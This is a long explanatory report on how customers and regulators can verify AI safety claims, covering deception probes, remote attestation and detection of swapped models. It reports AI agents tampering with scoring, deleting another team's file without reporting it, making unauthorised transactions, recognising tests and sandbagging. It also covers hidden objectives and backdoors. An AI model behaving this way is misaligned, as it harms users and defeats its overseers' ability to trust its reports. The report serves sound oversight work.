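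They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or that its bias or robustness stays within stated bounds. They think such tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, and that those claims need evidence from inside the model.

They also compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Seventeen are national or international instruments that followed a 2019 baseline, and they included the other four for comparison. For each, they asked how much access an outsider would need to verify the claims involved and how much outside evaluators normally get. They concluded that none of the 21 gave outsiders enough access to verify every claim.

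The inventory is weaker than the argument behind it, which would hold even if no law existed. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. One of the four was California's SB 53, which they say has no civil penalties, although it allows up to $1 million per violation. They also rely on what they think the rules imply. For example, a law that requires a summary of catastrophic risks doesn't explicitly require a developer to promise that its model has no hidden aims.

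### What evidence from inside a model could add

The best-known alternative to behavioural tests is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes as it runs to predict, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams looked for an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals clearly did better than one that had no access to its data.

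The probe results required the model's weights, its internal activations and a set of example answers held back for testing. Outside evaluators don't normally get all of this. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, which could change that at those two companies.

Even with full access, a probe this good would not support a claim that a model never deceives. If 1,000 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch 950 to 990 of them and miss the rest. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Researchers also have to train and test a probe on known examples of deception, and a model's real hidden aim might look different.

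Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are immature. A developer might train a model until the probe gave a reassuring reading, without changing how the model would behave. They therefore propose combining the probe with two other checks, because agreement between the three would be harder to fake than any single result. Examiners would alter parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changed as expected, and would compare the model before and after its safety training.

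They think outsiders could already run some of these checks on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set on models with 405 billion or more. If a pilot fails to make such evidence reproducible, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company that researches models' internal workings, so their employer could benefit if regulators wanted more evidence of this kind. But they ask only for voluntary trials, and they list results that would change their minds, such as behavioural tests that routinely caught hidden aims before release.

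### The case for narrower claims

Most of what the hospital needs to know is narrow enough for behavioural tests. It wants to know how often the assistant invents an allergy, leaves out a drug or obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter. Testers can count these failures, and the hospital can repeat some of the tests on its own records. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests often suffice for claims this narrow. Their best example is AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, because its tests can support most of its claims, such as how robust a system is against specified inputs.

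Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on bounded probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. A general-purpose model has no such limits. But the comparison works better for an assistant that does one job on one kind of document, with few permissions, than for an agent that can use a company's whole computer system.

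Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the harm that a hidden aim could do, and the hospital should want those limits anyway because of hidden instructions. Some researchers want developers to make this sort of argument formally, by showing that the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model worked against them. The developer would then attest to the safeguards, which examiners can test, and not to the model's aims.

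### Cheating rates by model

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, shows how a developer could state the rate of a behaviour. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. Faisal describes one case in which an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

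Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model in OpenAI's September card, and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

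A customer choosing between models at opposite ends of this range can rely on the difference, because it is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. Comparisons among the better models are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be nearly double its score.

The average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If a customer's work resembled that scenario, the model would cheat constantly, so customers should also ask for results by scenario. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment.

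A low rate of cheating is weak evidence of how a model behaves in other respects. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. A supplier could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it, so a common form should specify in advance which rates suppliers must report.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate but also prevents customers from rerunning the tests. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to upset them.

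### Rewriting a vague promise

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it called the model its most aligned and told customers that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". No customer could prove the second claim false, because it doesn't specify which tasks or how much confidence. It also compares Astra only with earlier models, which may have deserved little confidence.

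The system card contains the material for a better statement. Its 54,218 simulated coding tasks are the best starting point, because they came from real work and OpenAI published both the number of tasks and the number of flags. Assuming that the tasks were independent, 34 flags give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. OpenAI could have signed something like this:

> We ran GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks reconstructed from our employees' past work. Our automated monitor flagged it for serious misconduct in 34 of them (0.063%, 95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.09%). Serious misconduct means actions that users would not expect and would strongly oppose, such as deleting stored data without approval. The monitor may have missed some cases. In 9.6% of tasks, the model's reasoning showed that it knew it was being tested, so it may behave differently in use. This statement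 covers only the version and settings listed below, and lapses when we change either. It does not cover other kinds of work, deliberate attacks or aims that the model might conceal.

This version would attract fewer subscribers, but a customer's lawyer could hold OpenAI to it. If OpenAI's records showed 300 flags instead of 34, the statement would be false. An auditor with access to those records could also rerun the monitor, or have people read a sample of the unflagged tasks to estimate how many cases it missed.

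OpenAI also tested Astra on office tasks designed to provoke mistakes. With the default rules on when to ask for approval, the model still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 4.5%. The rates in normal use should be lower, but for a customer that wants Astra to buy things or handle email, these figures are a better warning than 0.063%.

Neither result covers invented allergies. The hospital needs a statement about those from its own supplier, which built the product and can test it on discharge letters like the hospital's. After the 3,000 clean trials, the supplier could attest with 95% confidence that the tested version of its assistant invents an allergy in at most 0.1% of summaries of such letters. It would also have to state who checked the summaries and how many invented allergies those checkers would probably miss.

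## How hardware can sign a statement about a running model

The hospital's supplier has evidence that the tested version of its assistant rarely invents an allergy. But the hospital cannot see whether that version is the one running, because the assistant runs on somebody else's computers. Remote attestation can help by letting the hospital check the chip's signed message about its software before sending a patient's notes.

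The software has to run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a model needs readable text. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges could read that text during processing or replace the model with a cheaper one. A TEE protects both the text and the model from such an administrator.

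### From the chip's signature to the customer's check

Remote attestation takes five steps:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the model. Changing a single line of code would change a hash.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the TEE.
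3. The chip signs the hashes and the public key with a separate signing key, which its design prevents anyone from extracting.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the hashes with the values that the supplier published for the approved version.
5. If they match, the hospital encrypts the notes with the public key and sends them. If they don't, it sends nothing.

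Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a hosted service that works roughly like this. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, customers can confirm that the TEE is genuine and runs the expected code "before you send any data". A Cohere program on the customer's side checks the evidence from AMD chips, while an Intel service checks the evidence from Intel chips.

The weights usually have to be measured separately, because they are so large that the TEE may load them only after it has started and the chip has measured the software. The program then has to hash the weights and add the result to what the chip signs. A customer who checked only the software's hashes would know which program was running but not which model.

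If all the hashes match, the customer knows which code and weights the TEE loaded, but not whether they are safe. An assistant that invented an allergy in every tenth summary would still have a valid hash. If the approved program copied every prompt into a log, the chip would still sign its hash correctly, and only someone who had read the code would know about the log.

### Attaching a test result to a model

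*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add a test score to this evidence. A developer does not want to share its weights, and an auditor does not want to share its test questions because the developer could train the model on them. Both may also be using a cloud company's computers that neither trusts. In the proposed design, the developer and auditor encrypt the weights and questions and send them to a TEE that neither they nor the cloud company can look into.

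The design has six goals:

- The evidence includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Each result belongs to an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the test data stay secret.
- Anyone can look up hashes of the software, model and audit, and can rebuild the software to check it.
- Nothing from one user's session remains for the next user to find.
- Users can check that an answer came from the audited model.

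Three protocols carry this out. The prepare protocol is for models too big for the TEE that will run the audit. A TEE starts from published software and issues a signed report containing its public key. The developer checks the report, encrypts the full model and uploads it. The TEE then quantises the model, storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file. It hashes both versions, encrypts the smaller one and returns it to the developer, and publishes a signed record that the smaller version came from the larger.

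The audit protocol starts a fresh TEE in the same way. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code from interfering with the rest of the TEE, and produces a single overall score. The TEE publishes the score and a signed record that links that score to the hashes of the model and the test, then shuts down.

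In the inference protocol, which covers everyday use, the TEE downloads the earlier records and includes them in its own signed report. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match the records. The user checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt. The hardware then signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score together, and the user gets this signed receipt with the answer.

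Suppose a summary listed a penicillin allergy that the patient did not have. With the receipt, the hospital could prove to a regulator that the audited model wrote that summary from the patient's notes, and that the model had received a certain score. The hospital would have to show the regulator the notes, since they were part of the prompt.

The records go into a transparency log, a public, append-only list in which later changes would be visible. Users can look up a score themselves, so a developer cannot easily show different scores to different customers. Users cannot tell from the log that an audit took place if its result never reached it. Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and alter network traffic, but exclude attacks that block the service. Whoever controlled the TEE's network connection might therefore be able to keep a bad score out of the log.

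The paper leaves out protection against replay, in which somebody passes off an old signed message as a new one, so anyone who builds a real version will have to add it. Its pseudocode for the audit also omits the score from the data that the hardware signs, although the text says the signature covers it. If an engineer copied the pseudocode literally, somebody could change the scores after the audit.

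A more basic difficulty for the hospital is that the TEE must compute the score itself. This works for multiple-choice questions, but not when a doctor checks summaries for invented allergies, because the doctor works outside the TEE. The supplier would need either an automatic grader inside the TEE, with the errors such graders make, or a separate signed statement from the people who did the checking. The receipt also just confirms the score the test produced, and that score would be misleading if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

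### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using a quantised version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions, news summaries and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on ordinary processors and the full-precision version on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

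| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

Per token (a word or part of a word), the TEE cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but its prices show that this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without a TEE ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU).

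Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. The protection slowed the four cores by only 10%, but the cost roughly doubled because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give the TEE four cores.

Even the prototype was affordable for a one-off audit. Writing 3,000 summaries of 300 tokens each would cost about $52 and take one TEE nearly six days, not counting the time to read the notes. The prototype would be too slow for a clinic, because a doctor would wait almost three minutes for each summary, compared with about a second and a half on the GPU.

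The smaller, quantised model also did somewhat worse, answering 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the TEE, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to the reduced precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The signed record correctly links the score to the quantised model, but that score is only an approximate guide to the full model, so a customer should check which model it is getting.

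### Protected GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection might reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Three sets of measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest a much smaller overhead, though the figures differ.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) found that switching on the protection in Nvidia's H100 GPUs reduced throughput by 4–8%. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs.

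*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100. Protection reduced the tokens produced per second by 15.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues advise companies to start by reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

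The smallest slowdowns come from Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

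But with standard software, the B200 penalty could reach 30–40%. Each instruction the processor sends to a protected GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for each round of tokens, protection made each round 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the instructions into a single package, the round took 4% longer than normal. Differences in software may also explain part of the gap between the two H100 studies, but Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the delays they measured.

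Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, so an independent replication would be useful. They did not measure the overhead of starting the TEE, producing the signed evidence, or spreading a model over several machines, as the largest models may require. They also assumed that the protection was secure. Wang and colleagues likewise measured only performance, on a system with one of its standard security features switched off.

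Protection is affordable for most purposes even with the less favourable H100 result, a loss of 17.5%. At that loss, a GPU service that normally costs $0.12 per 100,000 tokens would cost about $0.15. Cost is no longer a good reason for a hospital that already pays for a hosted assistant to go without remote attestation.

### Signing a record of an agent's run

Customers using an agent need to know what it did at each step and whether it had permission, so a receipt for one prompt and one answer is not enough.

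In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that records this inside a TEE. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which the EU's AI Act lets companies test systems before putting them on the market. KNOX splits the agent into two models. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The executor carries out the plan and is the only one exposed to outside material that might contain hidden instructions.

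KNOX uses the plan to produce a manifest that lists the expected actions in order, the permissions they need, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. A program called the reference monitor checks every action against the manifest before it happens, then allows or blocks it.

KNOX links the records of these steps in a chain. If mᵢ is the hash of the record of step i, and seqᵢ is its position in the run, then the chain's value after that step is

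cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the items together. Each value depends on the one before, so deleting, altering or reordering any step changes the final value. The chip signs that final value, together with a hash of how the run branched if several agents took part. One hardware signature therefore covers the whole run.

A regulator or customer who receives the record makes five checks:

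- The hardware signatures are valid and match the record's final value and structure.
- Recomputing the chain gives the same final value, so no step is missing or changed.
- The hashes of the weights match the models that the company says it used.
- Every allowed action matches the manifest, and every failed check led to a block.
- Each subtask has exactly one branch, so nobody has hidden or added an agent.

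In tests with simulated tools, KNOX blocked every action that departed from the plan and allowed every one that followed it. This result is unsurprising, because the monitor only has to compare two hashes. For the same reason, it also blocks harmless changes of plan. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where regulators could use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. A hospital that used the agent every day might find the restriction too rigid. If the planner misunderstood the request, the hospital would also get a valid record of an agent following the wrong plan.

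Applying privacy law takes more judgement. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that sends a patient's laboratory results to an insurer to arrange payment. If the agent sent the same results to a marketing company, different rules would apply. KNOX uses a language model to assess such cases. With two of the three executors the researchers tried, the monitor blocked every unlawful disclosure, and with the third it blocked 81.8%. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures.

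Some actions happen inside a tool, where the monitor cannot detect them. On a set of 100 unauthorised attempts to use the operating system, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding filters in the operating system stopped the rest. But the chip's signature does not directly prove that those filters are installed. Duddu and colleagues leave this for future work, so for now a customer would have to trust that the filters are there.

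Record-keeping added less than 1% to the running time in every test, on top of the TEE's own overhead, and the hardware signature took about four milliseconds.

### What the large providers offer

Customers of the largest AI services cannot get most of this evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern running models, using documentation from AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Five of its findings concern signed evidence.

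| Evidence | Available through the four providers' model services | Ansari's estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation of the TEE running the model | None | 2–3 years |
| A hardware-signed certificate for each answer | None | 5–10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None | 5–10 years |
| Signed test results | None | 5–10 years |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | In use |

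The signatures from Anthropic and Google let each provider's own system confirm that reasoning a customer sends back in a later request came from its model. An outsider cannot use them to verify which model ran.

AWS and Google both rent out trusted execution environments (TEEs) to customers who want to run their own software, but neither extends the protection to its hosted model service. Ansari concludes that the obstacle to remote attestation is the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology.

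Cohere's service supports that conclusion. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that the company launched it on 16 September, six days after the date on Ansari's paper. The service combines protected Intel or AMD processors with protected Nvidia GPUs, and costs no more than Cohere's standard dedicated service. A Cohere director told Kerner that every request returns a report on the hardware, software and security policies in use. Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on every request or only when the system starts. The director also did not mention a test score, so the report is not yet the receipt that Schnabl and colleagues proposed.

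Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research into servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read users' data. *OpenPcc* (2026) lists TEE-based designs from Google, Anthropic and Apple for private use of AI, but notes that outsiders would struggle to verify Google's assurances.

Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. Against a host with a government's resources, 17 were inadequate and three, including remote attestation, would help partially. Remote attestation would help only partially because such a host might compromise the manufacturer's keys or the service that checks them. Two governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement would face this kind of opponent, but a hospital buying from a commercial supplier would not. These ratings are one researcher's judgement.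 A second person independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed with Ansari on 5.

### What the customer still has to trust

With remote attestation, the hospital no longer has to take the host's word for what is running, but it does have to trust the chip maker, the people who wrote and checked the code, and whoever guards the building.

The chip maker vouches for the signing keys, so a dishonest maker, or a thief who stole its keys, could sign false reports. In the Cambridge prototype, AWS both provided the TEE technology and hosted the machines, so a customer that distrusted AWS would have gained little from the signed reports. Using Intel and Nvidia chips in another company's data centre separates these roles, but the customer must then trust both chip makers.

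Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to get accepted, but it puts the weights and test questions in more places, and one broken TEE would be enough to leak them.

A hash only identifies code, so auditors need the code itself to check what it does. Cohere has registered the approved hashes with Intel and plans to publish the full software that serves its models so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Until it does, a customer can check that the TEE is running the software Cohere approved, but has to rely on Cohere's account of what that software does.

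Some designs also leave much more code to check than others. Chrapek and colleagues explain that Intel's TDX, which several of these systems use, protects a whole virtual machine. That makes it easy to use with ordinary AI software, but the customer has to trust the entire operating system inside that machine. Intel's older SGX can protect a single program with a much smaller support layer, but it is harder to use for complex work.

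Physical access is the most awkward problem because the host normally controls the building. Researchers have broken protections of this kind, and some of their attacks required access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop a physical attacker, but Duddu and colleagues exclude such attackers from their security claims. They also say that manufacturers still need to build defences against some recent attacks. Given the past attacks, Duddu and colleagues' narrower claim is safer for a customer to rely on.

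A hospital can reduce these risks through its contract. The supplier's attestation could name the chip and firmware versions, and could lapse when the manufacturer announces a serious flaw. The hospital's software could then reject any machine still running the old firmware, because the chip's report includes the firmware's hash. The host could attest to who may enter the data centre and open the machines, which an ordinary security auditor knows how to check.

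Governments that distrust each other would need stronger hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would sign claims about what the chip was doing. Anyone could inspect the second processor's design. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also warn that the hardware could verify a test score without solving the problem of models trained to underperform on the test.

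### Proof without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. With each answer, the host would supply a mathematical proof that a particular model had produced it, and the customer could check the proof without seeing the weights. However, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, says that producing the proofs slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, the GPU in the Cambridge experiment would take about 25 minutes to write a 300-token summary. Researchers have demonstrated the method on small models, but Ansari considers it far too slow to be commercially viable for the most advanced ones. Protected GPUs reduce a model's speed by only a few per cent to perhaps a fifth when the software is well configured, so for the next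 few years customers who want signed evidence about a large model will almost certainly have to trust the hardware.

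## Tying a statement to the model the customer receives

The largest AI services do not offer remote attestation, so a hospital that uses one identifies its model by name. Suppose the supplier attested in March that its assistant invents an allergy in at most 0.1% of summaries. In June the hospital's software still requests the model by the same name, but by then the host may have updated the weights, compressed them to save money, rewritten the system prompt or added a safety filter. The statement would still be accurate about the March version, but the hospital would no longer be using that version.

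In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this episode to argue that people need to know which system a safety claim was about before they can rely on it.

### When a name stops identifying a system

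Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that somebody tested a particular configuration and found it had some property. The second is that people who request the system by name will reach that configuration. A configuration includes everything that could materially affect the tested behaviour, such as the weights, system prompts, connected tools, safety filters, serving software and hardware.

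A system's name is stable over a context, such as a year of use by hospitals in one region, if it refers to the same configuration on every occasion in that context. A claim is "bound" if the name it uses for the system is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can rely on the name to find that system again.

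The definition does not make clear how much a configuration can change before stability fails. It requires a name to lead to the same configuration every time, but the paper also says that stability fails when a name leads to "materially different" configurations. Moving a model to another type of chip changes the configuration but may not change the model's summary of a patient's notes.

The paper describes three threats:

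- **Routine change.** The developer or host updates part of the system as normal maintenance and keeps the name.
- **Serving that varies with context.** A host may try a new version on some users first, or apply different filters in different countries. An auditor and a hospital could then reach different configurations on the same day.
- **Concealed change.** A firm changes the system and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the prompts that it expects a tester to use.

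OpenAI's own version codes do not solve the problem. One of its older APIs returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes for six model names, using the same prompt, account and settings each time. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes. Even the most stable name, a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that was supposed to be fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its answers.

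An attestation therefore cannot use these codes to identify a version. They are weaker evidence that the models themselves changed, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, and a new code might mean only that the hardware changed. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

One of the two remedies Ristea and Mavroudis propose is remote attestation. This would expose even a concealed change to anything the trusted execution environment (TEE) measures, but only if the host takes part. A host could still change a safety filter on another server without altering the signed report.

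The alternative is behavioural fingerprinting, in which an outsider records how a model answers a set of prompts and later checks whether its answers have changed. The host doesn't have to cooperate, but if it knows the prompts, it can tune a new version to give the same answers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing those regularly. If only the answers to the secret prompts change, the host may have prepared for the public ones. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend remote attestation for regulatory decisions, and fingerprinting for research and for monitoring between audits.

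### Testing for substitution from outside

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answers are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A host can also write a system prompt that tells the model to give a different name.

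It is better to compare samples of output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test. Let k(x, x′) be the number of positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. If x and x′ come from the trusted copy, and y and y′ from the service, the distance between the two sources is

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

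where E means the average. If both sources run the same model, answers will match across the two samples about as often as they do within each sample, and the distance will be close to zero. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the samples many times and recalculate it. In summer 2024 this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per test.

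An honest service can be flagged because hosts choose how random the answers are (a setting called temperature), discourage repeated words and add default system prompts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five programs for running models and found that the choice of program could change a model's output even when the weights and settings stayed the same.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for these honest differences. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it:

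z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise the model would produce at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. The test then uses the temperature that brings the total of the z scores closest to zero, which removes most differences that affect every answer. Individual answers from another model should still stand out. The test flags the service if more answers score above 3 than honest settings would explain.

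Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 services they had classed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, so a customer who tested that service every week would get three or four false alarms a year. Most of the others had rates well below 1%. Mei and colleagues also simulated a host that secretly used another model for 10% of answers. With 200 requests, the test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never caught the main substitutes.

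The test was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one set-up with long answers, it caught the older release no more than 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. This matters to a customer with an attestation because a host is quite likely to switch between neighbouring releases. The test also accepts some compressed versions of the model, so a customer who wants to detect compression would have to recalibrate it. Because the test requires the model's weights, it cannot be used on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

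For closed models, a customer can compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong. Other models are less likely to give the same answers. The test measures how often the official service's answers differ from its earlier ones, then flags a reseller whose answers differ from those earlier ones significantly more often.

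One test for detecting substituted models caught all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues tried in their main experiment, with no false alarms in 46 comparisons of a model with itself. Even if those comparisons were independent, they would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 6%. On real reseller platforms, the test flagged 7 of 28 services. A check on GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. But the test uses the official service as its standard of comparison, so it won't show whether the developer has changed the model since signing its attestation.

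Other studies suggest that customers have reason to distrust resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. They found cases where models were replaced without notice and where earlier parts of a conversation were lost. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that get round developers' regional restrictions. Eleven of the 24 services they checked failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the three resellers tested on those questions.

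To find out whether a service has changed, a customer needs earlier answers to compare against. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each of the inexpensive services they monitored.

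The hospital could collect its first samples on the day the supplier signs the attestation. If a later test raised an alarm, the hospital would know that something had changed, but not what, or whether it affected allergies. A clean result is less informative, because a dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An alarm is therefore good grounds for demanding an explanation, but these tests can't replace a signed statement from the host.

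### Records from further up the chain

A customer that knows which model it is using may still want to know what went into it. The hospital's supplier might have downloaded an open-weight base model from a public website, fine-tuned it on discharge letters and packaged it with dozens of software libraries. An attacker could have tampered with any of these. An AI bill of materials lists such components in a form software can read.

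*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that firms sign their claims about these components and attach each claim to the hash of the file it describes.

The training claims cover the versions of the datasets and code, the software libraries, the training settings, the chips and the training logs. The release claims go into a bill of materials that covers the file's format, any code hidden in it, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs. The six training claims have no separate entry for the base model, so a firm that fine-tunes one should add its hash. Customers could then tell which products were affected if the base model's developer later discovered poisoned data.

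An automated gate checks these claims before a model enters a firm's systems for training, fine-tuning or deployment. It rejects unsafe file formats, verifies any signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use warnings from a trial run in an isolated environment. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records why.

In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signed version or convert the file to a safe format. If the model tries to contact an outside server during a trial run, the gate blocks it. Missing evidence alone leads to quarantine and human review, which seems sensible while so few models come with signed records.

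The paper has a plan for evaluating the gate but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test it with compromised software packages, malicious files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and models with hidden backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files will matter just as much.

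Even a complete set of records would not rule out a backdoor planted through poisoned data. The hospital also couldn't run the gate on a hosted model, so its supplier or host would have to run it and attest to the result.

### Machine-readable manifests

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose putting the main claims about a system into one signed file, which they call a manifest and compare to a nutrition label. A buyer's software could read the file and reject a product that lacked a required test, and regulators in different countries could apply their own thresholds to the same figures.

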